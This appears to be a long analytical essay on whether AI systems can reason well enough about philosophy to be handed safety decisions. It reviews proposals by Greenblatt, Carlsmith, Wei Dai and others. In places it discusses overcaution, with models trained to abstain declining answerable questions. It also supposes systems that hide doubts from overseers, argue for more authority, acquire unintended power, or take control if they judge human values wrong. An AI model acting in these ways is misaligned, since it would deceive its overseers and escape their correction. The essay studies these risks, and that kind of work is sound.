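A reader commenting on Forethought's website finds it far from obvious that people can recognize better reasoning than their own. The example of Parfit is weak evidence, since readers come to his books knowing his reputation. Developers could test the idea without any advanced AI by asking undergraduates to rank anonymous essays by students and professors, then comparing the rankings with those of leading philosophers. If the undergraduates mostly preferred confident writing to careful writing, that would cast doubt on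 even the first step of the ladder.

The steps after that would depend on AI graders, whose faults could accumulate. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 was a much more lenient judge than the human judges. If a grader like that chose the next generation, it would favour systems that raise weak objections, and those systems might grade even more leniently. Fin Moorhouse, who hosts Forethought's podcast, is also sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough for the plan to succeed.

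As a check, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that developers build several ladders with different AI systems and trust the conclusions on which they converge. As with the guru's followers, this helps only if the systems would not all have made the same mistake. He also concedes that the ladders might never converge, because an ideal follower of Kant might reason exactly as well as an ideal utilitarian. The developer would then have to choose between systems that reason equally well but disagree, even if the graders had made no mistakes at any step.

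People could stay involved by slipping arguments with known flaws into each round and checking whether the AI graders find them. This would catch a grader that had become careless, but not one that missed flaws too subtle for people to plant.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

Carl Shulman's plan is to test ways of reasoning on questions with known answers, then rely on whichever does best for philosophy. This applies Goldman's advice about checking experts' track records to rules of reasoning. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, the rules could differ in whether they prefer intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and in how they generalize from testable questions to untestable ones. Developers could also consult a mixture of the best few systems, so that the answer doesn't depend on one system's quirks.

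AI makes it much easier to compare styles of reasoning by how well they predict events. Greenblatt observes that people who favour a particular style have seldom left a long record of predictions, so nobody can say how well the style works. A developer could give an AI system that style, restrict it to what people knew in some past year, and count how many of its predictions about later events were correct.

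The main objection is that checkable questions may require different habits from uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog suggests, for example, that success on checkable questions might depend mostly on finding the simplest theory that fits the data. In ethics, a reasoner who starts from the wrong intuitions could do this perfectly and still be wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan gets developers about as close to right answers as they can get, and that if a superb record elsewhere is not enough, it is not obvious what would be. The reader who raised the objection on Forethought's website disagrees. The reader argues that if developers know of a relevant difference between the two kinds of question, they can adjust for it by careful argument, and they can ask whether each rule is plausible in its own right. In response, Bentham's Bulldog added some philosophical questions whose answers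 people are already confident about. The reader considered this an improvement, but pointed out that somebody still has to decide which philosophical answers count as right, and by what method.

Another reader defends the idea that good empirical reasoning carries over. Physicists are confident that a star still exists after it has passed beyond the edge of the visible universe, where nobody can observe it, because a well-tested theory implies that nothing special happens at that edge. Evidence can therefore support some claims that no observation will ever confirm. But this inference works because the same physical theory covers both the visible stars and the invisible ones, and no comparable theory covers both tomorrow's weather and the definition of manipulation.

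Causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same action in almost every ordinary situation, so two AI systems that followed different theories could have identical scores in forecasting, mathematics and science. They might still disagree about whether to keep an agreement with a rival that runs a copy of the same system. Developers could add versions of Newcomb's problem to the test and count the winnings, but people who would take both boxes deny that winning more money shows that a choice was rational. The plan is still valuable because it can eliminate bad ways of reasoning, but it can't choose between two that differ only on problems where people disagree about how to score the answers.

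### Reasons that people can check

Developers might avoid part of the problem by building systems that show their reasoning. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition, and argues that early advanced systems should not rely on it. People can seldom justify their intuitions, even though they can easily report them. A person who feels that a stranger is suspicious may not know why, and any reasons she gives later may not be the real ones.

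The essay compares this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo suggested strong moves almost instantly, without giving reasons. Another part searched systematically through possible continuations of the game. The essay favors AI advisers that resemble the search, and that are more like the philosopher Peter Singer than the Dalai Lama. Such an adviser would take moral views that people already share and work out their implications in steps that anyone can inspect. People would still supply the intuitions, and they could give the systems more freedom once they had good reason to trust them.

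The disagreement with Greenblatt is partly about the word "wisdom". He uses it to mean good judgment where feedback is poor, which could involve careful written reasoning. But there is also a substantive disagreement about what to build. One commenter takes the opposite view, that wise AI advisers are a promising goal.

The case for explicit reasoning is good, but it depends on the written steps being the ones that actually led to the answer. Steps that look sound one at a time can also add up to a weak argument. If an argument needs twenty independent premises and a careful reader is 95% sure of each, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36%, even though the reader found nothing to object to.

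Intuition is also easier to trust where outcomes are known. An experienced doctor who senses that a patient is in danger, and is nearly always right, deserves attention even if she can't explain why. Leaders could treat an AI system's unexplained hunches about next month's safety tests the same way. They have much more reason to demand an argument on questions whose answers never become known, because the system can't build a track record on them.

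### Checking advice about a successor

Suppose the company's honest system advises its leaders to train a stronger successor now instead of doing six months of safety work first. The leaders could start by testing its judgment on the company's earlier decisions to train or release models. The company will have private records of these decisions, which the system may never have seen. Staff could show it what the leaders knew at the time, ask for its advice, and compare that advice with what happened next. If an earlier model turned out to have a dangerous ability that testing had missed, a good adviser should at least have asked about the missing test. A dozen such cases would not prove that the system has good judgment, and nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out. But the leaders would have good reason to ignore a system that repeatedly overlooked warning signs.

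The leaders could also ask which claims the advice depends on and test those that can be checked soon. If the system recommends going ahead because monitoring is strong, it should be able to predict how many planted failures the monitors will catch this month. If it predicts nine out of ten and the monitors catch only five, its main reason for going ahead no longer holds.

The company could ask models from other developers the same question without revealing the first answer, then ask one of them to attack the first system's reasoning. Staff could also give two groups of advisers the same facts in opposite orders, one beginning with the risk of catastrophe and the other with the rival's progress. If the groups reached different decisions, the leaders would know that the presentation had affected the result. If systems that reasoned by very different rules all gave the same advice, the choice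 between those rules would matter less.

A trial project would take longer. The company might let the system run one month of the proposed safety research and have outside experts examine a sample of the work in detail. If the company chooses to wait, it can run the trial during the first of its six months and still change its mind afterwards, whereas if it starts training at once, it will be relying on advice it has barely tested. Even a month's delay is a disadvantage when a rival is close, but the leaders can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before taking a step they could not reverse.

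None of these tests would show how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to stay ahead. That judgment depends less on technical knowledge than the forecasts do, so leaders can more easily keep it for themselves. To do so, they would need the system to give its forecasts separately from its recommendation, so that they could accept one and reject the other.

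## Whether the competence comes by default, and attempts to train it

If a company keeps making its models better at mathematics and programming, they may also become good at philosophy, and the company could then spend its scarce time on other dangers. If philosophical skill lags behind, the company may end up with a system that can build its own successor but reasons badly about whether to do so.

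### Why it might come anyway

Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution gave people philosophical ability without selecting for it. He thinks a superintelligent AI system might likewise acquire it as part of a general ability to reason, though he could see it going either way. He adds that philosophy rarely needs experiments, so progress might be quick once the systems are good enough. They might also lack some human biases, such as our tendency to neglect the scale of problems we can't picture.

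One objection is that some philosophy may require consciousness. A system that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn human intuitions from text, and that current models already classify intense, pointless pain as bad. But learning a verdict that appears in thousands of books is much easier than extending it to a case nobody has written about.

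Cotton-Barratt expects systems close to strong superintelligence to have what he calls weak philosophical competence, because it would be useful for many tasks and developers can test for it. He is much less confident that they will be competent on questions that have no empirical answer.

The best evidence for competence by default is the LMCA finding that newer and larger models generally judge arguments better. Cooper and colleagues had feared the opposite, because training a model to please its users could worsen its judgment, and safety training could make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

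However, AI's philosophical skill can improve steadily and still fall behind its other skills. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 337 results on open mathematical problems in October 2026. There has been nothing comparable in philosophy. Weinberg expects AI to settle some philosophical questions too, such as whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment, but these are the questions most like mathematics.

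Practical judgment seems to lag as well. *EuroExec* (2026) gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, 413 questions about decisions that European executives face. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading the answers, and the models fell short of expert judgment. The models answered from a single prompt without tools or files, so they might do better in an ordinary job. The result doesn't show why they fell short.

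### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each answer, produced much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay by an AI safety blogger, suggests that the same training may damage open-ended thinking.

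The clearest problem with rewarding only correct answers is that it can teach a model to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right should guess, because a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing improves the average score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

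*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without saying what she weighs. A good answer would point out what is missing. Models with extra training in reasoning did this 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made the problem worse.

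Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. The final stage, which used verifiable rewards, made the models less likely to abstain. This is fairly direct evidence about the cause, though only for one family. All the models they tested are old now, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in newer ones and also traced it to their reasoning training.

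The damage may be easy to repair. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, made frozen copies of Qwen3 reasoning models and instructed the copies to abstain when a problem lacked information. They then trained each original to behave like its copy without the instruction. Ten small updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem improved abstention on seven benchmarks, including ones on history and graduate-level science. Before this training, the models had often noticed that a premise was missing but ignored it. Afterwards, they ignored it almost ten times less often. The original training had evidently left them able to spot the problem but in the habit of answering anyway.

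Training a model to abstain can make it decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that developers had trained this way. After the training, one small model correctly declined 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but it attempted only 44% of the questions it could have answered, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 49% to 23%. This was partly because it had learned to decline whenever the documents it was given did not contain the answer, even if it already knew the answer.

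None of this research tests philosophy. Noticing that a problem leaves out the dog's weight is much easier than noticing that a question about manipulation rests on a confusion. The checkpoint essay proposes measuring the harder skill with questions like "Which moral theory is correct?", which treat an unsettled matter as settled. If models stopped objecting to such questions as training on verifiable rewards continued, it would be much stronger evidence that this training harms philosophical reasoning.

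### Fewer ideas, or the same ideas in fewer words

Training on verifiable rewards may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces. In some experiments on mathematics and programming, the trained models solved more problems than models without this training on the first attempt, but fewer when both had many attempts at each problem. This is probably because training makes a model return to the kinds of solution that earned rewards before. Other groups dispute the finding and report that longer and better-designed training expands what models can solve.

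It is even less certain that this happens in philosophy. Researchers can show that a model's outputs become less varied during training, but they mostly measure variety in words and phrases. A model could have as many ideas as before and express them all in the same style. Some of the lost variety may also have been bad answers. Training on human preferences, which came into use earlier, reduces variety too, so verifiable rewards can't be the only cause.

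Even if an untrained model has a wider range of ideas, someone has to find the good ones. In mathematics, a checker can pick one correct proof out of a hundred attempts. A philosopher with a hundred accounts of manipulation has to read and judge them all, and may well prefer a bad one. So the extra variety would be much more useful to a developer that also had a reliable way to judge arguments.

### An earlier copy of the model

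The essay's main proposal is that a company's best philosopher might be a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the later stages of training make a model more confident and less imaginative, an earlier copy could be better at open-ended work. The company could train that copy separately and let safety researchers use it.

This is conjecture, and the essay labels it as such. Its author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on philosophical or strategic work. The Tülu results come closest, but they measure abstention, which is at most a small part of philosophical skill.

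There are also good reasons to expect more heavily trained models to do better. Philosophical research involves keeping track of a long argument, checking its steps and bringing together a large literature, and models owe much of their skill at these tasks to the training under suspicion. An early checkpoint might have a more original idea but fail to notice when it later contradicts itself. The essay suggests that developers might use one model to propose ideas and a more heavily trained one to criticize them.

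The comparison would be confounded, because companies mix different kinds of training. Even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate the written reasoning of older models trained heavily with it. Still, a first test would cost little. Several families of open models come in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. Researchers could give all three the same philosophical questions and have philosophers grade the answers blind.

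### What companies have reason to improve

Customers can quickly check whether a model's code runs, but they may never learn whether its philosophical advice was good, and they may prefer a confident answer to a careful explanation of why the question is confused. Companies therefore have a strong reason to improve the skills that customers can check quickly, even if other skills are no harder to train. Greenblatt writes in an essay for Redwood Research that wisdom will probably need deliberate work beyond the work done to improve general capabilities.

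Some people want to pay for philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros built to provide "philosophy on demand" to decision-makers. It breaks a question into tasks for AI models, which look for sources, develop arguments and raise objections. It records each argument's premises and how they support the conclusion, so that later inquiries can challenge or build on them. In one of Clay's examples, which is close to a handoff decision, a laboratory has to decide how much authority to give an AI research system that helped design the tests it has passed.

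Clay and Ontiveros chose to start with questions about AI research partly because funding is available for work on them. Their system already uses about two billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and they expect it to use hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects philosophy in general to become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant part of the research.

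Money could narrow the gap, but developers would still need a way to tell whether the philosophy is any good. Clay is asking philosophers to help decide what would count as success for a system like Pensatura. Until somebody has a convincing answer, buyers will have to judge it mostly by its speed and how persuasive they find it.

### Published odds

In 2024, Will Aldred, the reader who questioned Cotton-Barratt about philosophical competence, put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%". Aldred assumed that developers succeed in making the system try to do what people want, and counted it as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. One of Aldred's reasons was that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had improved far more in subjects like calculus and chemistry than in free writing.

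Aldred also wrote a question for Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The forecasters' combined estimate fell from 27% in late 2024 to 11% by early November 2025, when 44 people had taken part.

These numbers are far below the 60% that Bentham's Bulldog gives, but his estimate is about what people could build in principle, however long it takes, so someone could consistently accept all three. All three are guesses, including the one from Metaculus. Its forecasters have good records on questions that resolve within months, but Aldred warns that this question is very different from those.

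### Whether alignment training suppresses doubt

Wei Dai thinks developers may damage their systems' philosophical skill while trying to make them safe. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are objective moral truths, so a good thinker should be uncertain about both. But some views that deserve to be taken seriously imply that an AI system should not simply do what people want. For example, if there are objective moral truths and people are wrong about them, perhaps the system should follow the truths instead. A system that reasons well therefore can't be sure that serving people is right, and training that rewards it for being sure will discourage good reasoning.

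The system might fail to apply its moral uncertainty to its own values. It might also become convinced that there are no objective moral truths, because that belief is the easiest to reconcile with serving people. Or it might keep its doubts, and the training meant to make it safe might teach it to deceive people by hiding them.

The argument is weak where it infers disobedience from doubt. People often act reliably on commitments they are unsure about. A judge can apply a law faithfully while writing in her opinion that she is unsure whether it is just. Developers could likewise train a system's conduct without training its philosophical opinions, by rewarding it both for accepting correction and for admitting that it doesn't know whether accepting correction is always right.

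That may be harder than it sounds if a system's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does, as Dai assumes they can and as they do in people. The judge also has reasons to respect the law that still hold when she doubts one statute. Dai points out that a corrigible system would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about something very important, and it may be hard to give a system that knows this a good reason to go along with them. One reader suggests dividing the work so that some systems do philosophy without treating it as about themselves, others use the results to give people strategic advice, and simple tools just follow instructions. The reader isn't sure that this would remove the conflict.

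The evidence so far is thin. If safety training broadly damaged philosophical judgment, newer models might be worse than older ones at rating arguments. Cooper and colleagues did not find this, but newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways, and general progress could hide some damage. More importantly, Dai expects the worst distortion in a system's reasoning about its own values, which few tests cover.

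Researchers could test Dai's claim by giving a model paired questions before and after its alignment training. One question might ask whether a school is entitled to instil its founders' values in its pupils, and the other whether an AI company is entitled to instil its values in a model. If the trained model raised the usual doubts about the school but dropped them when the question was about itself, that would be good evidence for his view. If its answers to both questions changed equally, the training would probably have had a more general effect.

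### Training a judge of arguments

In August 2026, a team working with the LMCA dataset tried to train the skill directly by teaching Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to rate critiques the way their expert did (*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*).

The model rates each critique with a digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is 7.4. During training, they moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so that small errors were penalised less than large ones. This also stopped the model from reaching a middling average by giving 0 and 9 a probability of 50% each.

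They trained on ratings alone because writing out exemplary reasoning for each critique would take an expert far more effort than rating it.

The team split the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. The trained model did better than the original on all five splits, and on average it closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8. They then trained for longer on one of the splits, with the results below. The error is the same ranking penalty as in the 2025 LMCA tests, so lower is better.

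| Training | Error in English | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes through the data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques, especially those written by AI models. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 critiques by models as nearly worthless. The original model gave 29% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, and the trained model scored none of them that high. The trained model still did better than the original when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so it can't have relied only on the original wording, for example by giving low scores to anything that sounded like a model. It may also have relied on other superficial features that the rewriting left in place.

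A few hundred rated critiques are very little data by the standards of AI training, so the model probably already had much of the philosophical ability but wasn't using it. This fits a position between the optimists and the pessimists, in which general training produces a good deal of that ability but somebody has to draw it out on purpose.

The trained model still only copies one expert's taste. The team's next step, using such a judge to train models to write better arguments, is riskier than the first. Rewarding a model for high ratings will push it toward whatever the judge overrates, and the researchers expect this to be a major challenge.

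### Practice, examples and a competition

Developers can train forecasting more easily than philosophy, because they can eventually score forecasts against events. They can also correct some faults without retraining the model. If its 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, developers can use a simple statistical adjustment to report them as 70%. The checkpoint essay considers forecasting the easiest of the neglected skills to unlock for this reason. Developers can't make a similar adjustment to philosophical answers, because they have no outcomes to compare them with.

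Another common suggestion is to train models on good philosophy, starting with textbooks and journals. Models have already read a great deal of philosophy, good and bad. One user, who found them surprisingly poor at formal philosophy despite their skill at mathematics, suspects that the bad philosophy is part of the reason, since the internet contains far more bad philosophical reasoning than bad mathematics. A carefully chosen collection could help, but somebody with good judgment has to choose it. The idea has had some encouragement. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists a $3,000 prize for an essay called *Should we just be building more datasets?* and $4,000 for essays on training wise AI.

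The judges of that contest thought only one of its 90 entries was obviously written by a language model alone. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley's AI Philosophy Competition instead required AI to do most of the writing. Entrants also had to report how they had produced each essay. The judges will announce the results in January 2027. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and there is another $5,000 for creative methods.

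The reports on method may be more useful than the essays. They could reveal methods that get better philosophy out of both current models and their successors. Or, as one reader of the announcement predicted, they could consist mostly of fixes for quirks of current models that AI companies would soon have dealt with anyway.

The contest's rules let autonomous AI agents enter if a human "custodian" supplies a name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a complaint about this rule from Clips, an agent that had written an essay but had no custodian. Clips argued fluently that the rule excluded machines from a contest of machine philosophy. When Weinberg asked why it objected to the rule, it replied that it didn't quite object, and gave a reason he found muddled. He also wondered whether someone was playing a joke on him.

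With enough human help, AI can already write philosophy that a leading journal will accept, but a system that has taken over safety decisions would not have that help. In 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, like a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a doctoral student.

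### If the training works

Training can make a model better at philosophy and still cause the people who rely on it to be wrong more often. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 1% of a system's arguments were sound, and judges accepted 90% of the sound arguments and 5% of the unsound ones, so about 15% of the arguments they accepted were sound. Suppose training doubles the share of sound arguments to 2% but also makes the unsound ones more convincing, so that judges accept 15% of them. Out of 10,000 arguments, judges would then accept 180 sound ones and 1,470 unsound ones, and only about 11% of the arguments they accept would be sound.

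Dai has long worried that AI strong at persuasion but weak at philosophy could derail human thinking as well as fail to improve it. Philosophy corrects its mistakes slowly, through many people reading and objecting, and a flood of plausible arguments could overwhelm them. Academic philosophy already has a mild version of this problem. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals.

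Readers of AI-written philosophy also lose a clue about which arguments deserve their time. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that the fact that an expert wrote a text is some evidence that its view is worth considering, and that the same text from a language model would be weaker evidence. Training could worsen this by removing the clumsy mistakes that now make readers cautious.

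Better judges are probably safer to build than better writers, since people can use judges to find flaws in existing arguments. But the two are hard to separate, because anyone with a good judge can use it to train a writer. People may also stop looking for flaws themselves once they have a judge that usually finds them.

The most serious danger is philosophical skill in a system with bad aims. Such a system could argue very well for being given more authority, or interpret its instructions as permitting what its developers meant to forbid. Philosophical skill might also be dangerous in a system with decent aims. Dai believes that a competent person who is very uncertain about morality should gather resources and keep options open until the right answers become clearer. He thinks a competent AI system might decide to do the same on its own behalf, which could mean acquiring power its developers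 never meant it to have.

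## How much competence is enough, and what handoff plans ask for

A developer that trains its systems to reason better still has to decide when they reason well enough to take over. Writers on handoff give very different answers, mostly because they disagree about what people could do instead.

### As good as the best safety researchers

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt admits that nobody really knows what would be enough. He suggests a reasonable target would be AI systems that can compete with the top human safety researchers in ability, wisdom and judgment, and that try about as hard as those researchers do to make things go well. His baseline for the systems' aims is those of a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers doing the same work.

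The systems would have to stay that good through the equivalent of decades of work, without becoming deluded or falling into echo chambers. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty lies in meeting the standard for about a month, because systems that can do that could then work on meeting it for longer.

The AI systems would not have to beat people at every skill, since strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. But Greenblatt wants them to have wisdom, philosophical ability and skill at large-scale strategy before the handoff. A system that lacks these abilities may need them to work out how to improve itself safely, so he wants people to do that work until AI systems can do it better.

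A developer in a rush probably couldn't tell whether its systems had reached any fixed standard, but it could still ask whether handing off looked better than the alternatives. The indifference point is Greenblatt's term for the level of competence at which they look equally good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects a handoff to end in catastrophe 30% of the time. If it could slow down instead and face a 10% risk, its systems are not good enough. If a rival is about to build something dangerous and continuing without a handoff carries a 40% risk, the same systems are good enough. Greenblatt warns that handing off at the indifference point might become extremely risky as time runs out. A company could also reach that point without improving its systems, by letting its other options disappear.

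An expert standard is awkward when the experts disagree. Greenblatt names four people who he thinks would probably each have adequate judgment, although they disagree greatly with one another. They are Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting project *AI 2027*, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

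People with these views would give very different advice to a company deciding whether to train a successor. Someone who agreed with Soares would tell it not to build superintelligence at all, while Kaplan's company keeps training stronger models. If Soares is right, an adviser who recommended going ahead could cause a catastrophe, so Greenblatt can't mean that all four sets of current opinions are safe to act on.

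He expects evidence to clarify many of the disagreements, and thinks AI systems could do enough work to pursue several strategies at once and address many people's concerns. He also guesses that human researchers would agree more if they were as well calibrated, open-minded and free of motivated reasoning as he hopes to make AI systems.

That is plausible for disagreements about, say, how often a training method produces deception, because researchers can run the experiment. It is much less plausible for disagreements about what a system will do once it could take over, since the decisive evidence might be the takeover itself. Greenblatt would also combine several styles of reasoning, with weights that people choose. This helps mainly if the experts make different mistakes.

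### How well people forecast AI progress

People who forecast AI over the past two years tended to underestimate its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took between six and 18 months.

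| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
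| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Combining these forecasts would not have removed the error, because nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction. Choosing forecasters by their track records would not have helped either, since superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, did no better than the public on this subject.

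The results are less damaging to Greenblatt's standard than they appear. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 had published at leading AI conferences, but most were probably not safety experts. One of Greenblatt's four did well. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Even that scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

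Most of the misses also come from the same surprise, that progress stayed on the faster trend it had followed since 2024. Todd had often placed his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older one, and he might now look wise if progress had slowed. He also says that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

Epoch AI found smaller errors in an earlier set of forecasts, for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Cybench tests hacking skills, which are among the riskiest abilities for a developer to underestimate.

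An AI system with only the judgment of a typical expert from early 2025 would have misled a company about whether to train a successor. It would have underestimated both how fast a rival could catch up, which is a reason to hurry, and how powerful the successor would be, which is a reason to wait. Nobody could say in advance which error would do more harm.

Greenblatt hopes to do better than the experts by making AI systems superhuman at forecasting and calibration. On ordinary questions, the best systems already roughly match top human forecasters. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions. His first example is the conditional forecast, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. The forecasts that matter most for a decision about a successor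 are also conditional, since they concern what will happen if the company trains it now or waits.

### Safe systems first, harder philosophy later

Carlsmith would start with a lower standard and raise it in stages. Developers would first build AI systems that don't go rogue and use them for work that doesn't require them to think about values exactly as people do. He says this work includes empirical safety research and, more controversially, a lot of conceptual research, such as building safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for new kinds of AI.

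People would then use these systems to prepare for the questions that do need very human-like philosophy. The systems might help build successors that meet the higher standard, or help researchers emulate human brains on computers. They might also find ways to rely more on ordinary human thinking.

Carlsmith puts safety cases in the early stage because there is a fact about whether a new technology is safe, whereas some ethical questions may have no correct answer. The distinction is sound, but a developer also needs to know whether its system has found the right answer. Even when there is one, ten papers that all conclude a technology is safe can rest on the same false assumption.

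He worries that the plan can't postpone dealing with manipulation, since most of the systems used in the first stage could already manipulate people. Manipulation is one of the most delicate philosophical problems, and it may arise before the systems that were supposed to help solve it are available.

Developers could postpone part of the problem by at first giving AI systems only work that offers few opportunities to steer anybody, such as running experiments and returning results in a fixed format. A safety case is a document written to convince readers that something is safe, so a system that writes one has to know how to persuade people fairly. Safety cases are therefore a poor choice for this early stage unless people, or a separate system, assemble the argument from results they can check.

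### Waiting until the competence exists

Wei Dai doubts that the first systems able to build their successors will be competent enough to do it safely, and he prefers a pause to a handoff. Greenblatt mentions a pause of several decades as another option, though he expects it to be harder to achieve than a handoff.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. OpenAI also says it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

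However, OpenAI and Dai would end a pause under different conditions. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. A model that reasons badly could still pass that check if people can see its reasoning. Dai's worry would remain until people understood good philosophical reasoning much better, which he thinks could take several decades.

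A pause of six months or a year would still be valuable, because researchers could use it to build the long and laborious tests that Greenblatt expects to be a mess under time pressure. But somebody would have to decide when to end the pause, and they would need a standard of competence to do so.

### Handing off moral decisions too

Greenblatt wants people to keep the long-run decisions about values. Bentham's Bulldog, in his guest essay for Forethought on morally reflective AI, argues for handing those to AI as well. He would eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral philosophy and change their values when the arguments require it.

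He gives three reasons. Developers can build AI systems to be more virtuous than people, whom evolution shaped with no regard for morality. The systems could also be much more intelligent. And they could decide quickly, which may matter when technology changes faster than people can deliberate.

Much of the case rests on how bad he expects human decisions to be. He guesses that a world run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. He also guesses that an unguided world, which he expects without a handoff, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. If both guesses are right, people would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value by staying in charge.

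One source of such losses is disagreement about which populations are good. On one view, a population's value is the total welfare of everyone in it. On another, an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. A future that is ideal on the first view might contain enormous numbers of people just below the threshold, which would make it bad on the second.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand off to just any system. His conditions are the strictest of the proposals:

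- strong evidence that the systems are not scheming;
- real philosophical ability, including some moral views that people don't already hold;
- willingness to revise their values instead of locking them in;
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
- immense intellectual superiority, before they take over most decisions;
- a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the important decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

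Greenblatt's criteria partly conflict with those of Bentham's Bulldog. Greenblatt would test whether a system keeps its core preferences after long reflection and whether it still accepts correction. Bentham's Bulldog wants a system whose values can move away from those of its builders, so a system that met one set of criteria could fail the other.

One reader on Forethought's website posted a critique of the essay that they had asked an AI system to write. It included the objection that nobody could confirm an AI's moral judgment without already knowing the right answers. This is too strong, since graders can sometimes recognise good reasoning without knowing the right conclusion. But it is a serious problem for the condition that systems hold some views people reject, because the people checking may be unable to tell an original moral insight from a persuasive mistake.

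Another reader asked why an AI system aligned with human values would endorse a morality different from ours. If it decided that human values were wrong, it would have a reason to take control whether or not people agreed. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which human values govern nearby space and AI systems use distant regions for whatever is most valuable. He also notes that, on many philosophical views, what is truly valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection, which would make the conflict smaller than it seems.

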